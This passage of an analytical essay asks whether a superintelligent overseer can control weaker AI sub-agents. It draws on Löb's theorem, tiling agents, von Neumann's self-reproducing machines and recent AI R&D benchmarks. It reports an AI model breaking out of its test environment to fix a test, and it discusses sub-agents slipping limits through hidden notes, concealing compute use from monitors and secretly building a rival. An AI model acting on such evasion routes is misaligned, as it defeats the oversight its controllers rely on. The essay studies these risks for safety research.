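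Ngo also worries about coordination. Some service has to combine all the others to carry out new and complex tasks, which requires a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods. If that overseer has goals of its own, it can use the other services to pursue them.

Both objections have less force when a superintelligence does the building. Ngo expects divisions designed by people to lose to structures that a system learns for itself, because people aren't smart enough to understand how the best ones work, but a superintelligence might be. In the factory, the manager would itself be the coordinator, so it would have no reason to fear the coordinator. Drexler offered his model partly to show that people don't need to build a superintelligent agent, but such an agent might find the model more useful than people would.

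A narrow service also may not stay narrow. Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, imagines asking an AI for the best plan that its owner can carry out with the resources at hand. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act for itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. Drexler himself sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that services might together behave like an agent that nobody meant to build.

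The manager controls each agent's scope mostly through access, by deciding what the agent receives and may do. Intelligence helps the manager divide the work sensibly and notice when individually harmless permissions are dangerous in combination.

### Limiting its resources and lifespan

The manager can give a driver enough fuel for one trip and erase the driver's memory at the end of each shift. A driver that can't save anything from one day to the next has trouble carrying out a month-long plan. Drexler points out that physical memory in a digital system is a distinct part, so it is easy to let the system perform a task without learning from it.

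The factory can keep what its workers learn even if the workers have no memory of their earlier shifts. In Drexler's example, the developer of a fleet of self-driving cars collects every car's experience and uses it to train the next version. If 10,000 workers each work eight hours a day, the manager collects 80,000 hours of experience daily, about as much as one person gets in forty years of work. Every worker can start its next shift with the benefit of all that experience.

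Imposing these limits takes access to the hardware but hardly any intelligence, so a night guard with a switch could do it. Intelligence becomes important once the worker looks for a way around the limits, for example by leaving notes for itself on a delivery slip. Whichever side is better at searching will usually find such a loophole first. People who confine a superintelligence can close only the loopholes they think of, whereas the manager can probably think of any that would occur to a driver. This difference in capability is the best reason to think that the same limits hold a weak agent more securely than a strong one.

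### Checking its work

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern mentions that Bostrom considered using this as a safeguard for an AI that only answers questions, along with checking a random sample of the answers more thoroughly. A good timetable for 10,000 drivers is hard to devise, but a simple program can confirm in seconds that it never sends one truck to two places at once. This advantage comes from the problem itself, so even a less intelligent overseer has it.

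Other work takes judgement to check. Gwern warns that people who review an AI's answers will miss some bad ones and will check less as they come to trust the system. The AI's summary of a plan may also leave out a drawback that matters to them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, people at first improved the programs' play by choosing among suggested moves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. An overseer weaker than the agent can thus make the results worse. A superintelligent manager is more capable than the driver it oversees, and can redo the driver's work if it doubts the result.

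The manager can't redo every job without losing the benefit of having workers, so it has to check a sample. If it checks a random 1 per cent of jobs and one worker spoils a job every day, the chance that it has caught the worker is 63 per cent after 100 days and 97 per cent after a year. That is good enough for repeated, minor harms such as stealing bolts, but a worker could burn down the plant in a single job. The manager has to be fast enough to stop that job before it finishes.

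### Acting faster

A more intelligent agent may well be slower than a weaker one, because speed depends on computing power and program size, and small programs often run faster than large ones. The electricity program from the first section could cut the current before the manager finished reading its request. Even if a manager with 10,000 workers thinks 1,000 times as fast as each of them, it can give each worker only a tenth as much thought as the worker gives to its own job.

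The manager can insist on approving important actions in advance, but waiting for approval slows the work. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, improving the trading program can at most double the system's speed. A superintelligence would approve actions faster, but the time it took would still limit the system's speed.

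### The cost of keeping an agent weak

Each of these safeguards makes an agent less useful, but the loss is larger for some jobs than for others. For the drivers, it is small. Once they drive as well as a competent human, more intelligence would add little to their deliveries, and they don't need to remember last month or know how AI systems work. The manager could do any of their jobs itself, but it hires them because it can't be in 10,000 places at once.

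Restricting an agent to make it safer does more harm when its job is research. Gwern argues that an AI free to act also learns better, because it can choose which data to collect and where to spend its effort. Statisticians have long known that experiments benefit from this kind of choice. A medical trial whose results are checked along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. If the factory's manager makes the research agent safer by letting it only answer questions about old data, the agent will miss discoveries that it could have made by choosing its own experiments.

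The research agent is useful only if it finds something that the manager hasn't found. It doesn't always need to be clever to do that, because the manager may not have had time to look. Suppose the manager needs an hour to assess each of 40,000 possible alloys. Assessing them all would take it more than four and a half years without a break. A hundred copies of a research agent that needs five hours per alloy would finish in under three months, and the manager could then test the best few itself. The reply therefore applies to this kind of research almost as well as it applies to driving.

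It also covers some discoveries that the manager would never have made. An alloy may be hard to think of but easy to test for strength, price and rust. Tests are not enough when they can't reveal everything that matters, as with an alloy that turns brittle after twenty years or a machine whose design the manager can't fully follow. To get such a discovery, the manager needs an agent that understands something the manager doesn't. The agent is then no longer the weaker one in that part of the work, even if it is far less capable in every other respect.

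Keeping agents weak slows the manager down, and how much that matters to it depends on its competitors. A manager with none can keep its agents weak and wait longer for results such as better steel. If a competitor gives its own agents more freedom, the manager may fall behind, and Gwern expects this pressure to make any arrangement based on limited tools unstable.

A manager far more capable than its agents would have little need for their ideas, but it would still need their help because its time is limited. Weak agents can do the routine jobs. For its hardest research, though, the most useful assistants would be nearly as capable as the manager, and its intelligence would give it the least advantage over them.

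## Can an agent prove that a weaker agent is trustworthy?

The factory manager could stop spot-checking its workers if it could prove that they would never do harm. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked whether one agent could prove this about another. Their agents are idealised programs, each with a goal and a proof system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference). An agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing important.

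Switching on another agent is also an action, so it needs a proof. Suppose the manager is an agent of this kind and wants to switch on a worker with the same goal, rule and proof system. The manager can read the worker's code and prove that the worker never acts without a proof of safety. But the manager can't prove from this that everything the worker does will be safe, because of a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955.

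### Löb's theorem

In plain words, a proof system can't vouch for its own proofs in advance. Let T be a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write T ⊢ *p* for "T proves *p*". T can also express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. Write □*p* for the statement, in T's own language, that T has a proof of *p*. Then □*p* → *p* means "if T proves *p*, then *p* is true". Löb's theorem is that T can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway:

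If T ⊢ □*p* → *p*, then T ⊢ *p*.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with a famous conjecture that is false, though nobody knows it. If T could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if T proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true", T would also prove the conjecture itself, which is false.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then *p*". Suppose that T ⊢ □*p* → *p*.

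1. If T proves L, it can also prove □L, by checking the proof. Together, L and □L give *p*. So if T proves L, it proves *p*.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T ⊢ □L → □*p*.
3. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ □L → *p*.
4. The statement □L → *p* is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
5. T can check its proof of L, so T ⊢ □L, and step 3 then gives T ⊢ *p*.

If *p* is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □*p* → *p* amounts to the claim that T is consistent. T can't prove this claim without also proving that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

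Let *p* be "opening the furnace valve is safe". The manager can prove that if the worker opens the valve, then □*p* holds. To conclude that opening the valve is safe, the manager also needs □*p* → *p*, but T proves this only if it already proves *p*. The manager can therefore approve individual actions by proving each one safe, but it can't approve the worker's actions in general. Adding an axiom that all the system's own proofs are correct, including those that use the new axiom, would let the system prove anything, including that unsafe actions are safe.

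The difficulty doesn't depend on the details of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this. The difficulty also remains when agents search only for proofs up to some maximum length, as real computers do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such searches, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from weaker assumptions about how much work it takes to check a proof.

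Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. The same 2026 paper describes a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, two copies of this program each find the proof and cooperate. The manager might not welcome this cooperation if it wants its workers to inform on one another.

### Trust in a weaker proof system

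The manager can avoid this obstacle by using a stronger proof system than the worker. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, written □*p* → *p* for every *p*, where □ still refers to proofs in T. T+1 proves that T is consistent, and a manager that uses T+1 can give general approval to a worker that uses T. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises the result for a sequence of agents that each build the next. Each agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker, meaning that it proves some but not all of the same statements.

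If the manager uses T+3, which adds two more assumptions of the same kind, it can approve a research agent that uses T+2. The research agent can approve an assistant that uses T+1, and the assistant can approve a driver that uses T. The driver can approve only agents with systems weaker than T, so if the factory's work requires at least T, the chain ends with the driver after three steps.

A chain of agents that starts with a stronger system can be longer, but it still ends. Mathematicians can define a system T+ω that contains T+*n* for every finite *n*, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the position right after all the finite ones. But an agent that uses T+ω still has to give its sub-agent some particular T+*n*. If it chooses T+1,000,000, the chain can continue for a million more steps. Larger infinite ordinals don't prevent this either, because every descending sequence of ordinals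 is finite.

But only the number of generations matters, so the manager can approve 10,000 drivers as easily as one. If it has T+3, it can give them all T+2, and the limit makes no difference if the drivers never build agents of their own. The limit matters much more to a manager that rewrites its own software every night and wants a proof each time that the new version is trustworthy. If it started with T+3, it would have only T after three nights.

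Each step down also reduces an agent's mathematical power. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, which grows new branches in response. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic's proofs are correct makes it possible to prove the result for all heights. An agent with the weaker system might therefore refuse a safe action because it can't prove that some process will always finish.

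This is the only formal result that directly favours governing weaker agents over governing equals, but "weaker" here refers to axioms. An agent's axioms determine what it could prove with unlimited time, but have little bearing on how quickly it finds a proof or how well it plans. The usual axioms of set theory are far stronger than Peano arithmetic, yet they fit on a page and a very simple program can derive consequences from them. An unintelligent driver that used the manager's own proof system would therefore still fail to get general approval.

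The opposite case is more worrying. Under the theorem, a manager that uses T+1 could approve a research agent that uses T but runs on a thousand times as much computing power. This agent is the more capable of the two, and might find in a day proofs that would take the manager years and outwit it in every negotiation. The theorem therefore supports the reply that a superintelligence can control weaker agents only where a gap in intelligence happens to come with a suitable gap in axioms.

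The manager can also trust the worker's proofs only if the worker's goal is right. Suppose the manager wants steel delivered but has written the goal as "every truck arrives full". A driver could fill its truck with gravel and correctly prove that this achieves the goal. If the worker is a trained neural network, the manager may not know what goal to put into the proof, because of the goal misgeneralisation that Salib describes. Such a network probably doesn't act only on proofs either.

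### Approving an agent without predicting it

If the manager could predict everything the worker would do, it could prove each action safe in advance and would not need to give general approval. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why a designer usually can't work this way. Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than any human can't predict its exact moves unaided. As the program gets stronger, its author has more reason to expect it to win but is less able to predict its next move. Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must usually approve another agent's design without knowing exactly what the other agent will do.

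This principle constrains a more intelligent designer less, since it may be able to predict a weaker agent quite well. But a driver will meet road closures and broken cranes that the manager doesn't yet know about, and working out the right response to all of them in advance could take longer than the driving itself. So the manager needs to be able to conclude that whatever the driver does will be safe. Löb's theorem prevents it from reaching this kind of conclusion about an agent with the same proof system.

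One solution is to let the worker find proofs but not act on them. Weaver (2013) mentions this option, which reduces the worker to a theorem-proving assistant, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. The manager can check a finished proof line by line. It then has its own proof of *p* and no longer needs □*p* → *p*. Even an assistant with the same proof system as the manager is safe to use in this way, though, as usual, any action has to wait for approval.

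Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue the chain forever without any agent's proof system becoming weaker than T. The first uses an endless series of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each system includes the assumption that the next one's proofs are correct. The simplest version fails because T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof, which would let T₀ prove that its own proofs are correct.

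They repaired the series by adding a condition. If T is Peano arithmetic, T*ₙ* relies on the next system only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. An agent can check by calculation that any particular number meets this condition. But it can't prove that all numbers do, because that would prove set theory consistent, which is impossible in Peano arithmetic. Raising all the indices is then no longer a valid step, and each agent can approve the next.

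With this repair, T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every number. It therefore also proves that the condition fails for some number, and so that set theory contains a contradiction. Set theory is the usual foundation for mathematics, and nobody has found a contradiction in it. An agent that used this method would gain a reason to trust its successors by accepting a claim that is almost certainly false.

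The second method, parametric polymorphism, uses a single system with an unknown whole number *k*. If *k* is greater than zero and the system proves a statement, an agent may conclude that the statement is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*. Suppose a worker proves that opening a valve will keep the plant safe for *k* steps. If *k* is greater than zero, the manager can conclude that the plant will be safe for at least *k* − 1 steps. Each act of trust lowers the number by one, but the agents don't know what number they started with. Someone reasoning from outside the system can see that *k* could be arbitrarily large, since the system is consistent for every value. It isn't clear what *k* would stand for in a real factory, or why an agent should believe in it.

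Weaver's own approach adds a notion of "assertible" statements to arithmetic. He doesn't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible, and this lets a system affirm its own soundness in a restricted sense.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives a simpler idea. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors. If it accepts only successors that it can prove will always meet this requirement, Löb's theorem stops it from accepting its own copy. Payor changes the test so that a successor passes if it takes the chocolate and if, whenever it accepts another program, a proof exists that the other program passes the same test. The program accepts its copy under this test because it only has to prove that these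 future proofs will exist, not that they will be correct.

But it still rejects a program that searches for a proof that such a proof exists, although that program seems just as harmless. Payor calls the method brittle for this reason. A manager could use it to approve workers built to a standard pattern, but it would reject some good workers whose code differed slightly.

### From proof to probability

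A proof about a factory also needs premises about the factory. The manager may prove that a locked gate keeps thieves out, but it relies on a sensor to know whether the gate is locked. Hibbard argues that agents must assume prior probabilities for what they observe and for how reliable their memories are. He concludes that, because these assumptions are arbitrary, logical proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

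Giving up proof therefore loses less, and it also has a benefit, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. In its definition, one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity and a particular set of possible modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property trusts its later selves to keep it, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

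This kind of trust is much weaker than a proof of safety. A manager could trust a mediocre driver in this sense simply because every available change would make the driver worse.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, with a response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification can then be replaced by one that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For instance, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act as if it had. Self-modification therefore never has an advantage. But an agent that has already fixed every future choice has no later decisions of its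 own to trust, and the result doesn't help it decide whether to trust a worker whose actions it can't predict.

A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, which creates coordination problems. In an example from the paper, an agent must press a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability *q*, pressing green is worth $10*q* and pressing red is worth $5(1 − *q*). It will press red if *q* is below one third, even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. An agent that settles for a lower payoff in this way has a reason to modify itself.

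Demski and colleagues prove that this version has no such reason under five assumptions. One is that each modification changes only a single response and can't lead to further modifications. Another is that the agent knows how valuable its best future choice will be, even if it doesn't know which choice that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that this assumption nearly violates Vinge's principle.

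*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this second assumption. If the agent underestimates how good its future choice will be, self-modification can look better than it is by at most the size of that error. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error shrinks towards zero. The agent can still make large mistakes if they are rare enough, which is a serious limitation when one bad modification could be fatal. The strongest version of the result also requires the agent to keep trying every option, so it doesn't apply to an agent that gets only one chance.

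More importantly for a designer, the result covers only agents that modify themselves while keeping a single set of beliefs. A separate successor would form its own beliefs, and the paper leaves open how to extend a key step of the proof to two agents that may disagree, though it suggests that communication between them might help. According to notes posted by abramdemski (2025), Demski was already working on this idea, but the first informal proof sketch turned out to be wrong.

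The gap between theorem and practice is even wider for AI systems based on language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the existing guarantees as conditional results for idealised agents, and says it is an open question whether the requirements behind them survive long sequences of updates to real systems. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, that no automated check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The factory manager can therefore have a proof about a worker that reasons from weaker axioms towards a correctly written goal, but nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem about a worker that learns on the job.

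## Could a weaker sub-agent build a rival?

Without such a theorem, the manager has to rely on being stronger than its workers. It can outthink them, outspend them and replace any that misbehave. But it may not have these advantages over something the workers build. If a superintelligence ever exists, people will have built it, perhaps with help from earlier AIs. That would show that agents can build things much more intelligent than themselves, and the manager's research agent might do the same.

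Whether a weaker sub-agent could build a rival depends on the construction threshold, the level of ability above which an agent can build agents as capable as itself or more so. If every worker is below the threshold, each generation they build will be weaker than the last. If even one worker is above it, that worker's descendants may match or overtake the manager, even if the manager is far more capable than all of its current workers.

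### Von Neumann's machines

The idea of such a threshold goes back to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He used "complication" to mean how difficult the tasks an object can do are, not how intricate it is, and noted that two contradictory claims about it both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and apparently has to be, because it must contain a full description of the product as well as rules for making it. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced far more complicated descendants.

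Von Neumann concluded that both claims are true, but for machines of different sizes. A machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while a larger one can make machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He had no exact definition of complication and no good estimate of the minimum, but he expected it to be in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, such as girders, muscles and switches.

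To show that a machine can reproduce itself, he described one that floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Its constructor reads a coded description of a machine and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes. Its copier duplicates descriptions. Its controller has the copier make two copies of a description, has the constructor build from one, and attaches the other to the finished product. Given a description of the constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds another of its own kind, with the instructions for building the next. If the description includes an extra device, every descendant has that device too. A random change in the description of the extra device passes to later generations, so the line can evolve.

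Nothing in this machine is intelligent. Writing the description of a new machine takes intelligence, but following one may take very little. Keeping workers too unintelligent to design an AI therefore doesn't prevent them from assembling one if they find the plans.

The threshold also depends on what parts the worker starts with. Von Neumann warned that taking whole organisms as the elementary parts defines the problem away, because the parts already do what needed explaining. In the factory, a worker that has only sand and copper would need enormous ability to build an AI, while one that can reach trained models, software libraries and computers for rent already has most of what it needs. The manager can therefore raise or lower the threshold without changing the worker, by changing what it can reach.

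### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy later turned the threshold into a theorem about generation systems, in which machines make other machines. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) restates Menezes and Kabamba's definition of such a system as machines, resources and a function that gives what a machine makes from particular resources. A machine's generation rank is, roughly, the number of generations that can descend from it. A press that only stamps bolts has rank 0, and a machine that can build the press, but no other machine, has rank 1. In most cases the rank falls with each generation, so the line eventually ends.

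A line of machines that build other machines doesn't always die out. If only twelve designs are possible, any line of thirteen machines must use some design twice, and the steps that led from the first machine of that design to the second can happen again. So a machine that can have twelve generations of descendants can have any number of them. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy proved that a machine can avoid degeneration if and only if its rank reaches a threshold of this kind. They used the threshold to derive the minimum information needed to specify such a machine.

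They applied the theory to a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm from components. Without sensors, small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction continued. A manager could keep its research agent below the threshold by never letting it measure how well its creations work, but an agent that can't test its results is not much use for research.

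The 2018 paper extends the definition to sets of machines, because several robots may have to work together to build another. So fifty workers could be above the threshold as a group even if each is below it.

Generation rank counts an agent's descendants but doesn't measure their ability. A robot arm above the threshold can produce arms forever without producing anything smarter than itself. To threaten the manager, a sub-agent has to build something more capable than itself.

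### The argument from human builders

People's own example suggests that it could:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. A group of sub-agents that matches people in every relevant ability can build whatever people can build, given the same time, computing power and materials.
3. So a group of human-level sub-agents with those resources can build a superintelligence.

If the manager is a superintelligence that people built, the first premise is true. The second is close to a tautology. The manager's safety therefore depends on how many resources a rival would take, and people needed a great many to build the manager. Suppose it took 10,000 researchers 20 years, or 200,000 years of work. A hundred sub-agents secretly working on a rival at ten times human speed would do 1,000 years of work each year, so they would need two centuries. If they could read the earlier research and skip 99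 per cent of the work, they would need two years.

"Human-level" also covers a wide range of ability. Most competent people couldn't do frontier AI research, so the argument applies to the research agent and not the drivers.

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that limits placed on an agent do not bind the agents it creates. The manager may give the research agent a poor memory and a rule against hiring help, but if the agent writes a program and starts it on another computer, that program has a good memory and no such rule. Giving the agent a modest goal does not prevent this either. An agent that seeks only one cheaper alloy might decide that the surest way to get it is to start a program that seeks cheaper alloys without limit.

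The manager could forbid its agents from building other agents, but it would have to define what counts as an agent. The research agent's ordinary work includes writing programs that search for good designs, training models to predict the strength of metals and giving instructions to laboratory robots. A ban on all of that would end the research. A narrower ban would require someone to judge which programs are dangerous, and the manager's intelligence would help with that.

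Armstrong's point applies less to limits in an agent's surroundings. If the research agent's computer has no network connection, neither does any program the agent starts on it. Because such limits restrict both the agent and what it creates, the manager does better to rely on them than on rules it has trained into the agent.

### Would a research agent take the risk?

An agent that could build a rival might still choose not to. Gans considers the danger that a research AI, once a paperclip AI switches it on, will switch on a power-seeking AI. He dismisses this danger by applying his main result again. The research AI has no power, so the power-seeking AI would soon take its resources too. The research AI therefore leaves the power-seeking AI off. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it safely switches on the research AI.

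This is backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. The argument therefore depends on what is assumed about the last decision. Gans assumes that the research AI understands the danger, can't remove it and won't gamble, but a real one might differ in any of these respects.

Tighter restrictions make a rival harder to build, but they also make building one more attractive, because a closely confined agent has little to lose. Suppose the research agent values its present existence at 1 and the help of a loyal, powerful ally at 200, and expects to be left with nothing if the ally betrays it. It will build the ally if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 0.5 per cent. If the manager then starts erasing the agent's memory every night, and the value of its existence falls to 0.2, that threshold drops to 0.1 per cent.

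Other agents will misjudge the risk. The manager will probably employ many research agents over the years, and each has to judge it correctly. If 200 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they can control what they build, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will make this mistake. An agent may also not realise that it has a decision to make, for example if it sets out to train a better search program and ends up with one that makes its own plans. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, but this agent isn't trying to improve itself, so it may not recognise the danger.

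Finally, a research agent that can align the AI it builds has nothing to fear from it, but a powerful AI that is perfectly loyal to the agent would be a serious threat to the manager. The manager has presumably learned something about alignment to build its staff, so an agent that reads the manager's notes may not have to solve the problem again.

If nobody can control the superintelligent manager, then people, who are human-level agents, have already built the kind of system that Gans expects his research AI to refuse to build. That is some evidence that a weaker sub-agent might build one too. Gans's argument may well hold for the typical research agent, but one exception is enough to produce a rival.

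### How good are AI systems at AI research?

The sub-agent also has to know how to build an AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this knowledge, which is how to choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. Its eight new research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments, and a fixed coding agent carried them out, so that the model's programming skill would not affect its score. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

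The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 per cent of their solutions combined known methods. So the result may reflect the limits of what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip more than the limits of AI. A sub-agent may not need original ideas if the design of a powerful AI is already written down,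 but it would need some if the manager's abilities came from ideas that the manager had kept secret.

The tasks were easier than real research in one important way, because they came with a fast and reliable score. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that AI systems still depend on outside help of this kind. They apply von Neumann's threshold to self-improving language models, and suggest that a model must be able to obtain and use an adequate description of its own workings before it can keep improving unaided. They find that current models fall short of this standard. Models that revise their own answers soon stop getting better, and even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, relies on benchmarks that people designed.

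Building a rival doesn't require reaching this threshold. People are building ever more capable AI without a complete description of their own brains, and a sub-agent could also use published benchmarks. Current models can keep working without a ready-made score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, but the models made their own tests. The newer model often built its tests from public data as a stand-in for the hidden data.

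AI systems look weaker at deciding what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. However, the test counts a good idea against a model if nobody published it in 2026. People also don't fully agree on which research ideas are better. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's verdicts 77 per cent of the time.

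The most direct evidence comes from inside an AI company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

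Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of AI research, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold.

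AI systems well short of superintelligence already help build systems more capable than themselves, working alongside human researchers with a large company's computers and permission. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI will probably arrive in 2027 that a company would rather use without human researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. A workforce at that level would be above the construction threshold without human help, though it would still need the computers.

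### Computing power and concealment

Small experiments are easy to hide. A factory with 1,000 AI chips has 24,000 chip-hours available each day, and one attempt at a *TasteVal* task uses at most 40 of them, or one six-hundredth. A manager might blame the loss on a crashed program. But Jaffe and Sherburn caution that frontier development uses far more computing power than their tasks do. If training a rival took 500 chips for three months, it would occupy half the factory's chips, and even an inattentive manager would notice.

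A more efficient sub-agent needs less computing power to build a rival, so it has less computing use to hide. On the *TasteVal* measure, a sub-agent with twice the skill gets the same result in half the time on the same chip. The manager therefore can't set a safe allowance of computing power once and keep it unchanged as sub-agents become more skilled.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why automated research may be easier or harder to oversee than human research. AI systems leave extensive logs, and an overseer can monitor them continuously in a way that people would not accept. But they also produce more code, experiments and decisions than people do, all of which someone has to review, and people may not understand the results. Understanding the results is less of a problem for a superintelligent overseer, but the volume of work still grows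 with the number of agents.

The rival must also stay hidden long enough. If the manager has a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, the chance that it stays hidden is about 54 per cent over a year and 12 per cent over 41 months.

### A race between the designer and a rival

Suppose the manager has 1,000 units of resources and grows by 10 per cent a month. A rival starts with 1 unit and grows by 30 per cent a month. Each month the ratio of the rival's resources to the manager's increases by a factor of 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18. The rival catches up after about 41 months (ln(1,000) / ln(1.3/1.1)).

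| Month | Manager | Rival | Rival as a share of the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 3,100 | 23 | 0.7% |
| 24 | 9,800 | 540 | 5.5% |
| 36 | 30,900 | 12,600 | 41% |
| 42 | 54,800 | 61,000 | 111% |

The rival is hardly noticeable for two years, and then it catches up within eighteen months. A manager that watches only for competitors of its own size will notice it very late. The rival can also do harm before it catches up. If putting the plants out of action takes a twentieth of the manager's resources, the rival has enough after about 23 months.

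The difference in growth rates matters more than the manager's head start. Starting with a tenth of a unit would delay the rival by only 14 months. A rival that grew by 15 per cent a month instead of 30 would take about 13 years to catch up, and one that grew no faster than the manager would never do so.

A newcomer might grow faster than the manager because it can copy what others have worked out and put all its resources into growth, while the manager also makes paperclips and monitors its sub-agents. But if more capable AI speeds up AI research, as METR's findings suggest, the manager may grow faster instead. If the two growth rates were swapped, its lead would increase from 1,000 times to about 7,400 times in a year.

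*TasteVal* gives some idea of how much of a disadvantage it is to be behind. If the recent trend continues, a model a year behind the leaders needs about 16 times as much computing time to reach the same result. The quality of the final result has risen more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months, so given the same 40 hours, the leaders do only about 1.8 times as well as a model a year older. A weaker model can also partly catch up by spending more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think at much greater length between experiments, its efficiency became statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, at a total cost 42 per cent higher than the newer model's. But the gap between these neighbouring models is far smaller than the one between a superintelligence and its research agent.

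### Shorter routes to a rival

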